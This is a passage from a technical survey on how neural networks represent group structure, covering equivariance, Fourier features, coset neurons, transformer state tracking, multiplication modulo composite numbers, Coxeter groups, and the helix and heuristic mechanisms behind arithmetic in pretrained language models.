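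The hidden layer of the ρ-set circuit on S₅ is equivariant, although nobody imposed this. Multiplying the left operand by a group element gives each neuron the input that another neuron had before, so the group permutes the hidden neurons. The theorems about gradient flow don't explain why trained networks form coset neurons, and equivariance may be part of the reason. But a network can have equivariant outputs without an equivariant hidden layer, so the theorem about equivariant networks doesn't prove that coset neurons must form.

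The action of C₄ on the plane by quarter turns shows how a nonlinearity connects irreps. A quarter turn leaves |x| + |y| unchanged and reverses the sign of |x| − |y|. Both functions are piecewise linear. The first is an equivariant map from the plane to the trivial irrep, and the second is an equivariant map from the plane to the irrep in which a quarter turn acts as −1. By Schur's lemma, no nonzero linear map from the plane to either irrep is equivariant. The second function appeared in the pizza algorithm as |cos t| − |sin t|, where it doubles an angle.

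The only equivariant map from the sign irrep back to the plane is the zero map. A half turn leaves every number in the sign irrep unchanged but reverses every vector in the plane, so an equivariant map must send each number to a vector equal to its own opposite, which must be the zero vector.

Gibson and colleagues prove that, in general, a nonzero piecewise linear equivariant map from irrep L to irrep K exists exactly when every group element that acts as the identity on L also does so on K. They describe this as a flow from low frequencies to high ones, because the ReLU of a sine wave contains components at multiples of its frequency. They suggest that someone learning a low-frequency function can ignore much of the high-frequency part of the network.

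This advice is less useful for the networks in the earlier sections. Multiples of a frequency wrap around on a cyclic group. Modulo 8, frequency 1 can feed frequency 2, and 2 can feed 4, but neither step can be reversed. Modulo a prime, every non-trivial frequency is faithful, so the 56 frequencies modulo 113 can all feed one another and have no order among them.

*Piecewise Linear Equivariant Maps for Compact Groups* (2026) extends the question to compact groups, which include the continuous rotations. Continuous rotations allow far fewer of these maps. For example, a rotation-invariant function on the plane depends only on the distance from the centre, so it can't be made of finitely many linear pieces unless it is constant.

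### When invariance forces a Fourier transform

Convolutions have Fourier structure because of how people design them. Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023), in *Harmonics of Learning*, prove that networks of a certain kind must have it if they are invariant, however they became so. The input is a signal with one number for each element of a finite group, and the group acts by shifting the signal. If the group is commutative, each neuron has a complex weight W(g) for every element g and computes a weighted sum of the signal. The theorem has four conditions:

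- No shift of any input changes the output.
- Shifting the input has the same effect as shifting the weights the opposite way.
- If two sets of weights have the same size in every neuron and compute the same function, they differ only by a factor of absolute value 1 in each neuron.
- No neuron has all its weights equal to zero.

In this case, the first two conditions imply that shifting the weights by g leaves the function unchanged. The third implies that the shifted weights equal the original ones times some number u(g) of absolute value 1. Shifting by g and then by h multiplies the weights by u(g)u(h), so u(gh) = u(g)u(h), and u is a one-dimensional representation. The weight W(g) is then W(e) times the complex conjugate of u(g), so the weights have a single frequency.

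For non-commutative groups, the weights are matrices, a unitary matrix replaces the factor u(g), and each neuron's weights must span all matrices of their size. Each neuron's weights then form an irrep, up to one fixed matrix. If the weights are also orthonormal (up to an overall scale), the neurons together contain every irrep once and form the complete group Fourier transform.

The theorem depends mostly on its third condition, which holds for a neuron that outputs the squared absolute value of its weighted sum. Ordinary networks fit the theorem less well because their weights are real. A single real neuron with a ReLU is invariant to every shift of every signal only if all its weights are equal, in which case its output depends only on the signal's average. For deep networks, the theorem covers only the first layer, which must have complex and mutually orthogonal weights. Marchetti and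 colleagues leave real weights and attention as open questions.

The theorem also doesn't cover networks that predict products, because they must tell group elements apart rather than ignore a shift. *Math for AI safety* notes that the representations provably appear in the networks the theorem covers, whereas people found them in product networks by inspection.

### Reading an unknown group off the weights

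In *Bispectral Neural Networks*, Sanborn, Shewmake and colleagues (2022) had already used the connection in the other direction. They trained networks to be invariant to a commutative group that the networks had to learn from data, then recovered the group from the weights.

*Bispectral Neural Networks* introduces an architecture that imitates the *bispectrum*, which for a cyclic group consists of the products F(j) · F(k) · F(j + k)*, where F is the signal's Fourier transform and the star means complex conjugate. A shift rotates F(j) and F(k) by angles that add up to the rotation of F(j + k), and the conjugate cancels them, so the product stays the same. Squared amplitudes are also invariant but discard all the phases, whereas the bispectrum preserves everything about the signal except the shift. The network replaces the Fourier waves with trainable weights, which resembled waves running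 around rings of pixels after training on rotated images.

To recover the multiplication table, one scales each neuron's weights so that the identity's weight is 1, then lists each group element's weights across all the neurons. If the weights are irreps, multiplying the lists for g and h entry by entry gives the list for gh. For addition modulo 3, with ω = e^(2πi/3), the element 1 has the list (1, ω, ω²) and the element 2 has (1, ω², ω). Multiplying the first list by itself gives the second, so 1 + 1 = 2. If the weights are imperfect, one picks the element whose list is closest to the product.

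Marchetti and colleagues extended the method to non-commutative groups. They trained on pairs of random signals related by an unknown group element, using a loss that favored equal outputs for each pair and nearly orthonormal weights. They recovered the correct multiplication tables, up to relabelling, for C₆, S₃ and the eight-element group C₂ × C₂ × C₂. Most of 20 runs still succeeded with noisy data until the noise was about half as large as the signal. Beyond that, the method soon failed completely.

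The test was easier than it looks because the design specifies the number of elements and the dimensions of the irreps. C₆ and S₃ are the only groups with six elements, and their irreps differ in dimension, so the dimensions alone identify the group. Training only had to match input positions to group elements. Three groups have eight elements and eight one-dimensional irreps, so the result for that case is better evidence that training discovered the group.

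### Rotated copies of features in image models

Image classifiers usually have no built-in rotation symmetry, but they learn some. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes transformed copies of the same feature, connected by weights with a matching symmetry. The best-known examples are the curve detectors in InceptionV1, a convolutional classifier from 2014. Each detector responds to curves in one orientation, so as a curve rotates, the activity shifts from one neuron to the next.

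Those researchers inspected neurons by hand. Many features are now thought to be spread across combinations of neurons, so *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) automated the search with a version of the crosscoder. Gorton made 32 versions of each image, 16 rotations and their mirror images, and recorded InceptionV1's activations at the corresponding point in each. The crosscoder had to reconstruct all 32 sets of activations from those for the original image alone. Each feature in its dictionary therefore has 32 blocks, one for each group element.

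Rotating or reflecting a feature is equivalent to reordering its blocks, so a program can check whether one feature is a transformed copy of another by trying all 32 orders. Grouping features this way produced clusters that largely matched the families people had proposed earlier. The clusters were more distinct than those from a standard sparse autoencoder, which learns its dictionary without the transformations.

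Comparing the blocks within one feature shows the feature's own symmetry. A curve feature matched itself only after a full turn, while a line feature also matched itself after half a turn. The transformations that leave a feature unchanged form a subgroup, and the feature's distinct copies correspond to the cosets of that subgroup. A perfect line is unchanged by the identity, a half turn and two reflections, so it should have 32/4 = 8 distinct copies. A perfect arc is unchanged by only the identity and one reflection, so it should have 32/2 = 16.

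Gorton shows the symmetries of only three features and judges the clusters from a two-dimensional map. The paper demonstrates a method, but without ablations it can't establish that the classifier relies on these families.

### Putting a number on learned symmetry

*The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) compares many networks by transforming the input by a tiny amount, undoing the transformation in the output, and calculating how fast the result departs from the original output. Its *local equivariance error* is the average squared rate of change, divided by the number of outputs. This error is zero for an equivariant network, and the chain rule splits it into contributions from each layer.

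In measurements of 410 pretrained image classifiers, the more accurate ones had lower translation equivariance error, and at equal accuracy convolutional networks were no more equivariant than transformers. A smoothing filter designed to protect translation symmetry reduced the error less than larger models, more data or better training did.

Convolutional networks commute with shifts by whole pixels, but they still have some translation error because a real object can move by half a pixel. A row of M pixels can't represent a wave with more than M/2 cycles. When a ReLU creates multiples of a frequency, those above the limit show up as lower frequencies, an effect called *aliasing*. The frequencies wrap around as numbers do in modular arithmetic. Aliasing is harmless for whole-pixel shifts, but after a half-pixel shift the aliased wave moves by the wrong distance.

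Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, also found that translation equivariance correlates with accuracy. In their experiments, reducing a model's capacity made it more equivariant, while Gruver and colleagues found that larger models were more equivariant. The two teams measured equivariance differently, so it is hard to know whether the conflicting results come from the networks or the measures.

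Measures can certainly go wrong. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, tried two of them on networks whose correct ranking they knew, because one was exactly equivariant to rotation by construction:

| Network | Local equivariance error | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly equivariant by design | 0.9999 | 0.0000 |
| Trained with rotated examples | 0.3702 | 0.0087 |
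| Trained without them | 0.6413 | 0.0425 |
| Untrained | 0.2518 | 0.4601 |

The local error ranks the equivariant network last because the calculation assumes that hidden features transform in a particular way, and this network's features transform differently. It ranks the untrained network first because that network's features barely respond to the input, and so barely change under rotation.

The alternative, *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), needs no such assumption. It measures how similar the network's activations are for every pair of inputs in a batch, then compares this table of similarities with the one for the rotated inputs. If rotating the input multiplies all the activations by the same orthogonal matrix, the two tables are identical and CKA is 1. But CKA can miss equivariance when the features transform in some other way, and it largely misses aliasing. At angles that don't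 fit the pixel grid, a direct calculation gave errors a hundred to a thousand times larger.

This criticism hardly weakens the survey of 410 classifiers, because an object's class shouldn't change when the picture shifts slightly, so nobody has to guess how the outputs transform. But the division of the error among layers does depend on such a guess. Schlesinger and colleagues also trained standard networks with and without rotated examples. The rotated examples made the last layer more equivariant on most tasks, though not on colouring black-and-white pictures.

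### When the symmetry is only approximate

Schur's lemma still holds approximately when a layer T is only approximately equivariant. If T differs from ρ(g)Tρ(g)⁻¹ by at most ε for every g, then averaging ρ(g)Tρ(g)⁻¹ over the whole group gives a layer that commutes with the group exactly, so it obeys the lemma, and is within ε of T. Marchetti and colleagues prove a similar result for recovering a group's multiplication table. Recovery still works if the invariance and orthonormality are slightly off, but the allowable error is smaller for larger groups.

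A bigger problem is that both results require near-symmetry on every possible input, but researchers can check an image network only on a sample of images. The network could behave in any way on images outside that sample. Gruver and colleagues found that classifiers were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and even less equivariant on medical images of tissue and retinas. Group tasks avoid this problem because the multiplication table contains every input.

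In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that an attention layer can be approximately equivariant on the data without having the weights that equivariance on all inputs would require. They trained small transformers on 3D point clouds, with 16 randomly transformed copies of each shape. An attention layer is equivariant to rotation if rotating the points doesn't change the attention between them and the value matrix, which determines what each point passes on, commutes with every rotation. By Schur's lemma, such a value matrix must be a multiple of the identity. The learned matrix wasn't, yet rotating the test shapes hardly changed the attention or the inner products between the points' values.

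For translations, the same team found that attention concentrated on a single point and the layer's output tended to oppose its input, as it would if the network subtracted that point's position from all the others. In a stripped-down network, this worked only when connections added the layer's input to its output. Rotations, translations and changes of scale were each easy to learn, combinations of them were harder, and transformations that distort angles were hardest. Santos-Escriche and colleagues have not yet intervened on these mechanisms to confirm that the networks depend on them.

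Even built-in symmetry can be approximate. *Using and Abusing Equivariance* (Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert, 2023) showed that changing the image size by one pixel can break the exact rotation symmetry of common designs. The cause is subsampling. Keeping every second pixel in a row of five leaves the first, third and fifth, and a reflection maps these three positions onto themselves. In a row of six, the same rule again keeps the first, third and fifth, but a reflection moves them to the sixth, fourth and second. The networks with broken symmetry generalised significantly worse to rotations and reflections they had not seen in training.

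Photographs also depart from the theory at their edges. Shifting a photograph pushes part of the scene out of the frame, so the shifts can't all be undone and don't form a group acting on the picture. The irreps of translation are waves that cover the whole image, but the early layers of image models typically contain Gabor filters, which are waves confined to a small region. Marchetti and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't explain these filters, and they suspect that extending it would require groupoids, which are like groups except that only some pairs of elements can be combined.

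## Harder algebra: long products, infinite groups and multiplication without inverses

The findings about irreps and cosets come mostly from networks that multiply two elements of a finite group. It isn't obvious that they hold for longer products, infinite groups, or multiplication where some elements have no inverse.

### Learning one irrep at a time

In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti and colleagues give a network k group elements and train it to predict their product. They also generalise the one-hot encoding by choosing a list x of |G| numbers, one for each group element, and encoding g by rearranging the list the way multiplication by g rearranges the group. If x contains a single 1 and is otherwise 0, this is the one-hot encoding. Other lists have larger Fourier coefficients at some irreps than at others, which affects the order in which the network learns the irreps.

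The analysis relies on *alternating gradient flows*, a description of training that Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Alternating Gradient Flows*. It applies to two-layer networks whose weights start out close to zero. At first every neuron is dormant, meaning that its weights are too small to affect the output. Training then alternates between two steps:

1. Each dormant neuron turns towards the weights with the highest *utility*, which is the average match between the neuron's output and the error that the active neurons leave. While a neuron is small, its direction changes much faster than its size, so it settles on a feature before it has any noticeable effect. The loss stays nearly flat.
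2. The first neuron to grow large enough becomes active. The active neurons quickly adjust together to minimise the loss, which drops sharply. The error that remains defines a new utility for the neurons that are still dormant.

The loss therefore falls like a staircase, with one step for each feature. Kunin and colleagues used this to show that a network learns modular addition one frequency at a time, starting with the strongest frequency in the encoding. They proved that real training approaches the idealised staircase for one simple type of linear network, but did not prove this in general.

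Marchetti and colleagues extend the analysis to every finite group and any number of elements. A neuron's utility is highest when its weights all lie in a single irrep and its complex conjugate, much as in the theorem by He and colleagues for pairs. Of the irreps it has not yet learned, the network next learns the one with the largest value of

‖F(ρ)‖^(k+1) / (Cd)^((k−1)/2).

Here ‖F(ρ)‖ is the largest singular value of the encoding's Fourier coefficient at ρ, and d is the irrep's dimension. C is 1 if the irrep is its own conjugate and 2 otherwise.

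In the one-hot encoding, all the coefficients have size 1, so low-dimensional irreps come first. On S₃, the sign irrep scores 1. The triangle irrep scores 0.71 for a product of two elements, but only 0.25 for a product of five. Marchetti and colleagues trained networks on products of two to five elements, and the delay between the sign irrep and the triangle irrep did grow with length. (They also changed the size of the starting weights from one length to the next, which affects the timing too.)

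They present this as a form of the strong universality that Chughtai and colleagues tested, and say it was hard to detect because the effect is small for pairs. But the order depends on the encoding. For products of two elements of S₃, a coefficient just 13% larger than the sign irrep's is enough for the triangle irrep to come first. The formula also doesn't explain why S₅ networks learn the standard irrep more often than the standard-sign irrep, because the two have equal scores with one-hot inputs and the theorem assumes there are no ties. The analysis of the second step also assumes that a whole group of neurons becomes active at once and that they all keep to their irrep. Marchetti and colleagues observed the neurons keeping to their irrep in experiments but did not prove that they must.

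### What a longer product costs

A two-layer network has to combine all k elements in one step. Two squaring neurons can multiply two numbers, as an earlier section showed. Three numbers take four neurons that cube their inputs:

24abc = (a + b + c)³ − (a + b − c)³ − (a − b + c)³ − (−a + b + c)³.

In general, k numbers take 2^(k−1) neurons of this kind. For a commutative group, Marchetti and colleagues show that (k + 1) · 2^(k−1) · |G| neurons are enough to learn the task exactly. For addition modulo 113, that is 678 neurons for two numbers and 636,416 for ten. They trained 800 networks on sums of two or three numbers, and the results were consistent with this formula. The proof does not rule out learning the task with fewer neurons, and some narrower networks found partial solutions, often after unstable training.

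A recurrent network multiplies k elements by reading them one at a time and updating a running product. It can use the same two-element multiplier each time, so its width doesn't depend on k, but it needs about k steps. At every step, each neuron passes information only to neurons of the same irrep.

A deeper network can multiply neighbouring pairs simultaneously. Here is how it would multiply eight elements of S₃:

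| Stage | Elements |
|---|---|
| Input | (12), (23), r, (12), (13), (12), r, r |
| After layer 1 | r, (13), r, r² |
| After layer 2 | (23), e |
| After layer 3 | (23) |

In the first layer, (12)(23) = r, r(12) = (13), (13)(12) = r and rr = r². The second layer computes r(13) = (23) and rr² = e, and the third multiplies those two results. Associativity allows this regrouping because the elements stay in the same order. A recurrent network would also need seven multiplications, but would have to do them one after another. With pairing, each doubling of the length adds one layer, so 1,024 elements need only ten layers.

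Marchetti and colleagues built the recurrent and deep solutions by hand. They say that gradient descent reliably finds efficient solutions of this kind, but their theory of training covers only two-layer networks.

### How transformers track permutations

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) had already described the pairing scheme for transformers in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*. They studied finite-state machines, which read a sequence of symbols and update a state after each one. Multiplying group elements is a special case in which the state is the running product. They proved that a transformer with about log T layers can simulate any such machine on a sequence of length T.

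For some groups, a network can multiply a sequence of any length with a fixed number of layers. In S₃, let s be the swap (12) and r a 3-cycle. Every element is either rᵐ or rᵐs, with m equal to 0, 1 or 2. Because sr = r⁻¹s, moving a cycle to the left past a swap reverses it. A network can count the swaps to the left of each position, modulo 2, and then add up the values of m modulo 3, subtracting those with an odd number of swaps to their left. Attention can add up a whole sequence at once, so two rounds of counting are enough.

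Groups that break down into counters like this are called *solvable*. S₅ is not solvable, because the even permutations of five objects form a group whose only normal subgroups are the identity and the whole group. Liu and colleagues showed that S₅ has no shortcut of fixed depth and reasonable width unless the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same. Most computer scientists expect them to differ.

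Liu and colleagues also trained transformers to simulate 19 machines on sequences of 100 symbols. The best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on every machine, including S₅, but the solutions were brittle. A network trained to track parity did worse when the proportion of ones changed, perhaps because it had learned to count the ones and had rarely seen the new totals. Accuracy also dropped sharply on longer sequences. The researchers could interpret only a few simple networks, so they did not establish which shortcuts the others used.

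In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained GPT-2 and Pythia language models, some already pretrained on text, to give the running product at every position in sequences of 100 permutations from S₃ or S₅. They considered four possible algorithms: multiplying one element at a time, a fixed-depth shortcut, pairing (the *associative* algorithm), and a *parity-associative* algorithm that computes the product's parity in the early layers and the rest by pairing.

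In the associative algorithm, each position holds the product of the last two permutations after one layer, the last four after two layers, and so on. Seven layers are enough for 100 permutations. Every trained model that Li and colleagues examined closely resembled one of the last two algorithms, and five kinds of evidence separated them:

| Evidence | Associative | Parity-associative |
|---|---|---|
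| Activation patching | Parity and the rest of the answer recover together | In the middle layers, the answer recovers except for its parity |
| Linear probe for parity | Fails until the last layer, if it ever succeeds | Succeeds from the early layers |
| Attention | No heads that favour odd permutations | Some early heads attend mostly to odd permutations |
| Longer sequences | Parity and the full answer fail at the same length | The full answer fails at a shorter length than parity |
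| Training | Parity and the full answer improve together | The model learns parity first |

For the patching test, they changed the first permutation in a sequence, then restored the original activations at one layer for every position up to a chosen point. If the original answer returned, the restored activations must have carried the missing information. In both types of model, the number of positions they had to restore grew roughly exponentially with depth, as pairing predicts.

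The associative models usually generalised better to longer sequences. The order of the training data alone could determine which algorithm a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two algorithms, while Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they were pretrained and the parity-associative one if they were not. Training a model on parity first pushed it towards the parity-associative algorithm. This is an example of the weak universality that Chughtai and colleagues found, in which networks share principles but reach different solutions from run to run.

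Li and colleagues caution that although each algorithm would produce these signs, finding them does not prove that a model uses it. The evidence against the other two candidates is stronger. They found no sign of the complete fixed-depth shortcut, even on S₃, where two rounds of counting would be enough.

They did not explain how the models multiply two permutations, the step on which the matrix and coset accounts differ. In parity-associative models trained on S₃, the six products lie at the corners of a triangular prism, with the even permutations on one face and the odd ones on the other. The edges between the faces pair each even permutation with an odd one, and the pairings differ between runs. There are only six ways to pair three even permutations with three odd ones, and each gives the left or right cosets of some two-element subgroup, so any prism of this kind would show cosets.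 The evidence from S₅ is more informative. In one model, the products clustered by the position of object 1, although two of the five positions shared a cluster. The permutations that put object 1 in a given position form a coset of a 24-element subgroup.

Later experiments suggest that transformers rarely learn a general procedure for long products. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026), transformers trained on S₅ learned a largely separate solution for each sequence length. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) reports that a two-layer transformer did no better than chance on products of more than eight permutations, even with eight times the training budget of a modified version that solved every length up to 12. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), Siems, Grazzi and colleagues rewrote the task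 as code that occasionally prints the state. Some recurrent networks did well, but transformers still failed.

### Multiplication without inverses

The matrix account scores a candidate c by multiplying the product by c⁻¹, so it can't apply directly when c has no inverse. In *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (July 2026), Chen, Hasan and colleagues studied such a case. They trained one-layer transformers to multiply modulo numbers that are not prime, using 30% of each multiplication table and including the numbers that have no inverse. For example, 3 has no inverse modulo 15, because 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 both give 12, so the first factor can't be recovered from the product.

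The numbers modulo 15 fall into layers according to their greatest common divisor with 15:

| Greatest common divisor with 15 | Numbers | Identity within the layer | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 4, 7, 8, 11, 13, 14 | 1 | C₂ × C₄ |
| 3 | 3, 6, 9, 12 | 6 | C₄ |
| 5 | 5, 10 | 10 | C₂ |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | One element |

Each layer is a group under multiplication, with its own identity. In the second layer, 6 × 3 = 3, 6 × 9 = 9 and 6 × 12 = 12, so 6 is the identity. The powers of 3 are 3, 9, 12 and 6, and then they repeat. Multiplying by 3 is therefore like a quarter turn, and the layer has the Fourier structure of addition modulo 4.

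Chen and colleagues propose that the network first finds the layer that contains the product and then computes within it as the matrix account describes, using inverses that work only in that layer. For 4 × 3 = 12, the inverse of 12 in its layer is 3, since 12 × 3 = 6, which is the layer's identity. At frequency 1, the correct answer (12) scores 1, the candidates 6 and 9 score 0, and 3 scores −1.

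Their main network multiplies modulo 165, which is 3 × 5 × 11 and gives eight layers. They ordered the numbers within each layer by the structure of its group and took the Fourier transform of the embeddings. For the five largest layers, the results were:

| Greatest common divisor with 165 | Numbers in layer | Main frequencies | Share of embedding variance | Share of logit variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
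| 1 | 80 | 8 of 79 | 97.0% | 71.2% |
| 3 | 40 | 7 of 39 | 96.8% | 76.5% |
| 5 | 20 | 5 of 19 | 95.0% | 86.9% |
| 15 | 10 | 4 of 9 | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| 11 | 8 | 4 of 7 | 99.1% | 86.8% |

The result is most striking for the largest layers, because four frequencies out of seven or nine is not a sparse pattern. The local characters explain less of the logits in the two largest layers, similar to the unexplained remainder in networks trained on S₅. One attention head also had blocks that matched the layers, and similar patterns appeared with other random seeds and moduli.

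The evidence for the first step, finding the right layer, is weaker. The logit comparison included only candidates from the correct layer, so it doesn't test how the network rules out candidates from other layers. Chen and colleagues suggest that attention directs information to the right layer, but a version of the network without attention learned the task just as well, and faster. They also acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational, since they have not yet tried ablations or patching.

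A simpler explanation could account for many of the same patterns. A number modulo 15 is determined by its remainders modulo 3 and modulo 5, and its layer depends only on which of these remainders are zero. A network could handle each prime separately and treat zero as a special case, without identifying the layer. Chen and colleagues found that different layers reuse the frequencies of the primes they share, as this explanation predicts.

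Their account also requires that no prime divides the modulus more than once. Modulo 12, the numbers 2 and 10 form a layer, but 2 × 2 = 4, 2 × 10 = 8 and 10 × 10 = 4. Every product falls outside the layer, so the layer has no identity and lacks the group structure that a Fourier transform would need. Nobody has yet worked out what networks do in such cases.

### Words in an infinite group

An infinite group has no finite multiplication table, and a network can't have a separate logit for every element. Grigsby, Lin and colleagues therefore chose a different task in *Can Small Transformers Learn the Language of Coxeter Groups?* (November 2026). Coxeter groups are generated by reflections. The one they studied, Ã₂, contains the symmetries of a plane tiled with equilateral triangles.

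Three reflections, a, b and c, generate the group, so every element is a product of them and can be written as a word in these letters. Repeating a reflection undoes it, so aa cancels. Any two of the letters also satisfy a rule like aba = bab. An element can therefore have several shortest words, and the network has to predict which letters they can begin with (the left descent set) or end with (the right descent set). For aba, both sets are {a, b}.

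The transformer had one attention layer and about 800,000 parameters. Grigsby and colleagues trained it on words in *normal form*, the alphabetically first of an element's shortest words. Averaged over four runs, it was 100% accurate on left descent sets and 99.96% accurate on right ones. The network makes a prediction after every letter, and different words often begin the same way, so only 2% of the beginnings in the left task's test set were absent from training. A harder split, in which 16% were new, is better evidence that the network generalised, and it got all of those right too.

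The network did much worse on less orderly words. Its test accuracy started to fall at the fifth letter on random words of length ten, and at the eighth on words without immediate repeats. Grigsby and colleagues conclude that the quality of the data mattered most. But the tasks also differ greatly in difficulty. Only 30 words of length ten are in normal form, compared with 1,536 without immediate repeats and 59,049 in total, and a network given arbitrary words has to work out which letters cancel.

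The attention patterns suggested two results about the group, which were then proved by hand. On the right task, the last position attended mainly to every second letter. The researchers proved that the last letter of a shortest word is always in the right descent set, and that the only other letter that can be in it is the second-to-last. The second-to-last letter is in the set exactly when some letter an even number of places from the end equals the letter two places after it. In abaca, for example, the third and fifth letters are both a, so the set is {a, c}. The match can also be far from the end, as in abacb, where the first and third letters match. Applying the rules twice gives abacb = babcb = bacbc, which ends in c.

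On the left task, 44 to 51% of the last position's attention went to the first six letters of 36-letter words, compared with 17% if attention were uniform. Grigsby and colleagues proved that the first six letters of a normal-form word always determine its left descent set. They suspect experts already know both results but could not find either in print.

It is less clear how the network uses these facts. New networks trained with only the first five letters visible reached nearly 100% accuracy, while those trained without the first five stayed below 70% on test words. This shows where the useful information is, but because the researchers hid the letters during training, it doesn't show what the original network computes. They did not extract a circuit or look for irreps. Since 1993, mathematicians have had a finite-state machine for processing words in Coxeter groups that implicitly contains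 a method for finding descent sets, but Grigsby and colleagues have not yet looked for it in the network's weights.

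## Observation of pretrained language models: how they do arithmetic

Language models learn arithmetic while learning to predict text, from data that nobody designed around a group. The integers form an infinite group under ordinary addition, and mapping each integer a to rotation by aθ gives an irrep for any angle θ. Addition modulo 113 allows 56 frequencies, but ordinary addition allows infinitely many, and the group structure favors none of them. Researchers have nevertheless found the same few frequencies in many language models. They usually describe each frequency by its period, the amount by which a number has to increase to return to the same place on the circle.

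### Waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Zhou, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2-XL to add numbers up to 260. It answered 99.7% of unseen sums correctly. They converted the output of each layer into scores for the possible answers and took the Fourier transform of those scores. The strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. For 15 + 93, whose sum is even, one layer of neurons raised the scores of all the even numbers.

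These periods arise because any function of a number's last digit is a constant plus waves with periods 10, 5, 10/3, 2.5 and 2, and the model used four of these five. The numbers that end in 8 are also a coset of the multiples of 10, so a last digit can be described by either waves or cosets, as the S₅ neurons can.

The team then removed waves from the layers' outputs, which lowered accuracy as follows:

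| Waves removed | From attention layers | From neuron layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periods longer than about 10 | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Periods of about 10 or less | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Removing the long waves from the neuron layers tended to make the model's answers wrong by 10, 50 or 100, while removing the short waves from the attention layers made them wrong by less than 6. These interventions show that the model depends on long waves for the size of the answer and on short waves for the last digit.

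The short waves came from pretraining. GPT-2-XL had none when it was trained from random weights on only the sums, and it reached 94.4% accuracy. GPT-2-small reached 54% when trained the same way, but 100% when Zhou and colleagues gave it pretrained embeddings and kept them fixed.

The evidence about closed models is much weaker, because researchers could see only the models' answers. All the errors GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made were multiples of 10. A person who forgets to carry a one is also wrong by 10, so this pattern doesn't show that a model uses waves.

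### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three language models without fine-tuning them. On the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J was right 80.5% of the time, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%. They describe each number's activations as a generalised helix, made of a line along which the number grows and four circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100.

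Take 36 + 59. On the circle of period 10, 36 sits at 6/10 of a turn and 59 at 9/10. Their angles add up to a turn and a half, which is the position of every number ending in 5. On the circle of period 100, the sum sits at 95/100 of a turn, close to 94 and 96 and far from 45. Scoring each candidate by the cosine of the remaining angle, as in modular addition, gives:

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
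|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 94 or 96 | −1 | 0.309 | 0.809 | 0.998 | 1.116 |
| 85 or 105 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.809 | 3.809 |
| 45 or 145 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 195 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The short periods rule out the neighbours of 95, and the period of 100 rules out most other numbers ending in 5. Only the line can separate 95 from 195. The equal weights are a simplification, because in GPT-J the circles with longer periods are larger, which would widen 95's narrow lead over 85 and 105.

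To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J an addition problem with its first number changed, then replaced the activations at that number with those the helix formula predicts for the original number. They measured how much this raised the logit of the original answer. At the best layer, the helix produced 86% of the rise that the original number's real activations did. The circles alone produced 82%, and a polynomial curve produced 37%. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. This is good causal evidence that the model uses the helix for addition. For multiplying by 1.5 and for integer division, a generic summary of the activations did better than the helix, so the model's representation of numbers must have other structure too.

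The neuron layers do most of the calculation. Layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of the most important 1% of neurons with fitted periodic functions of a, b and a + b, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with those neurons' real inputs.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" calls this the clock algorithm, but could not find the step that combines the two helices. The pizza algorithm also produces waves in a + b, so the evidence does not fully justify the name. The helix for a + b mattered less in Llama-3.1-8B, which has a different type of neuron.

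The role of attention is less clear. Zhou and colleagues attribute most of the computation of the last digit to attention layers, while in GPT-J attention mainly moves the operands to where the neurons can use them. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports the same split between attention and neurons as in GPT-J for models that are good at arithmetic, but no clear split for weak ones. GPT-J also has a few late attention heads that pass on a sum the neurons have already computed. If GPT-2-XL has similar heads, they could explain why removing short waves from attention harmed its arithmetic so much.

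### Many partial rules

By contrast, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had argued in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama-3 models use a "bag of heuristics" instead of a single algorithm. One neuron in Llama-3-8B responds when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and others respond when the first number is even. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of answers that fit its rule, and the right answer ends up with the highest score.

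For each of the four basic operations, the researchers sorted 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons in Llama-3-8B into rules like these. The sorting is correlational and fairly loose. A neuron counted as following a rule if its strongest inputs overlapped with the rule's inputs by more than 60%, and the researchers chose the types of rule after looking at the neurons.

Their ablations are stronger evidence. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer, chosen to match the problem, brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they tested. When Llama-3-8B got a problem wrong, it still had enough applicable rules, but together they supported the right answer less than on problems it got right.

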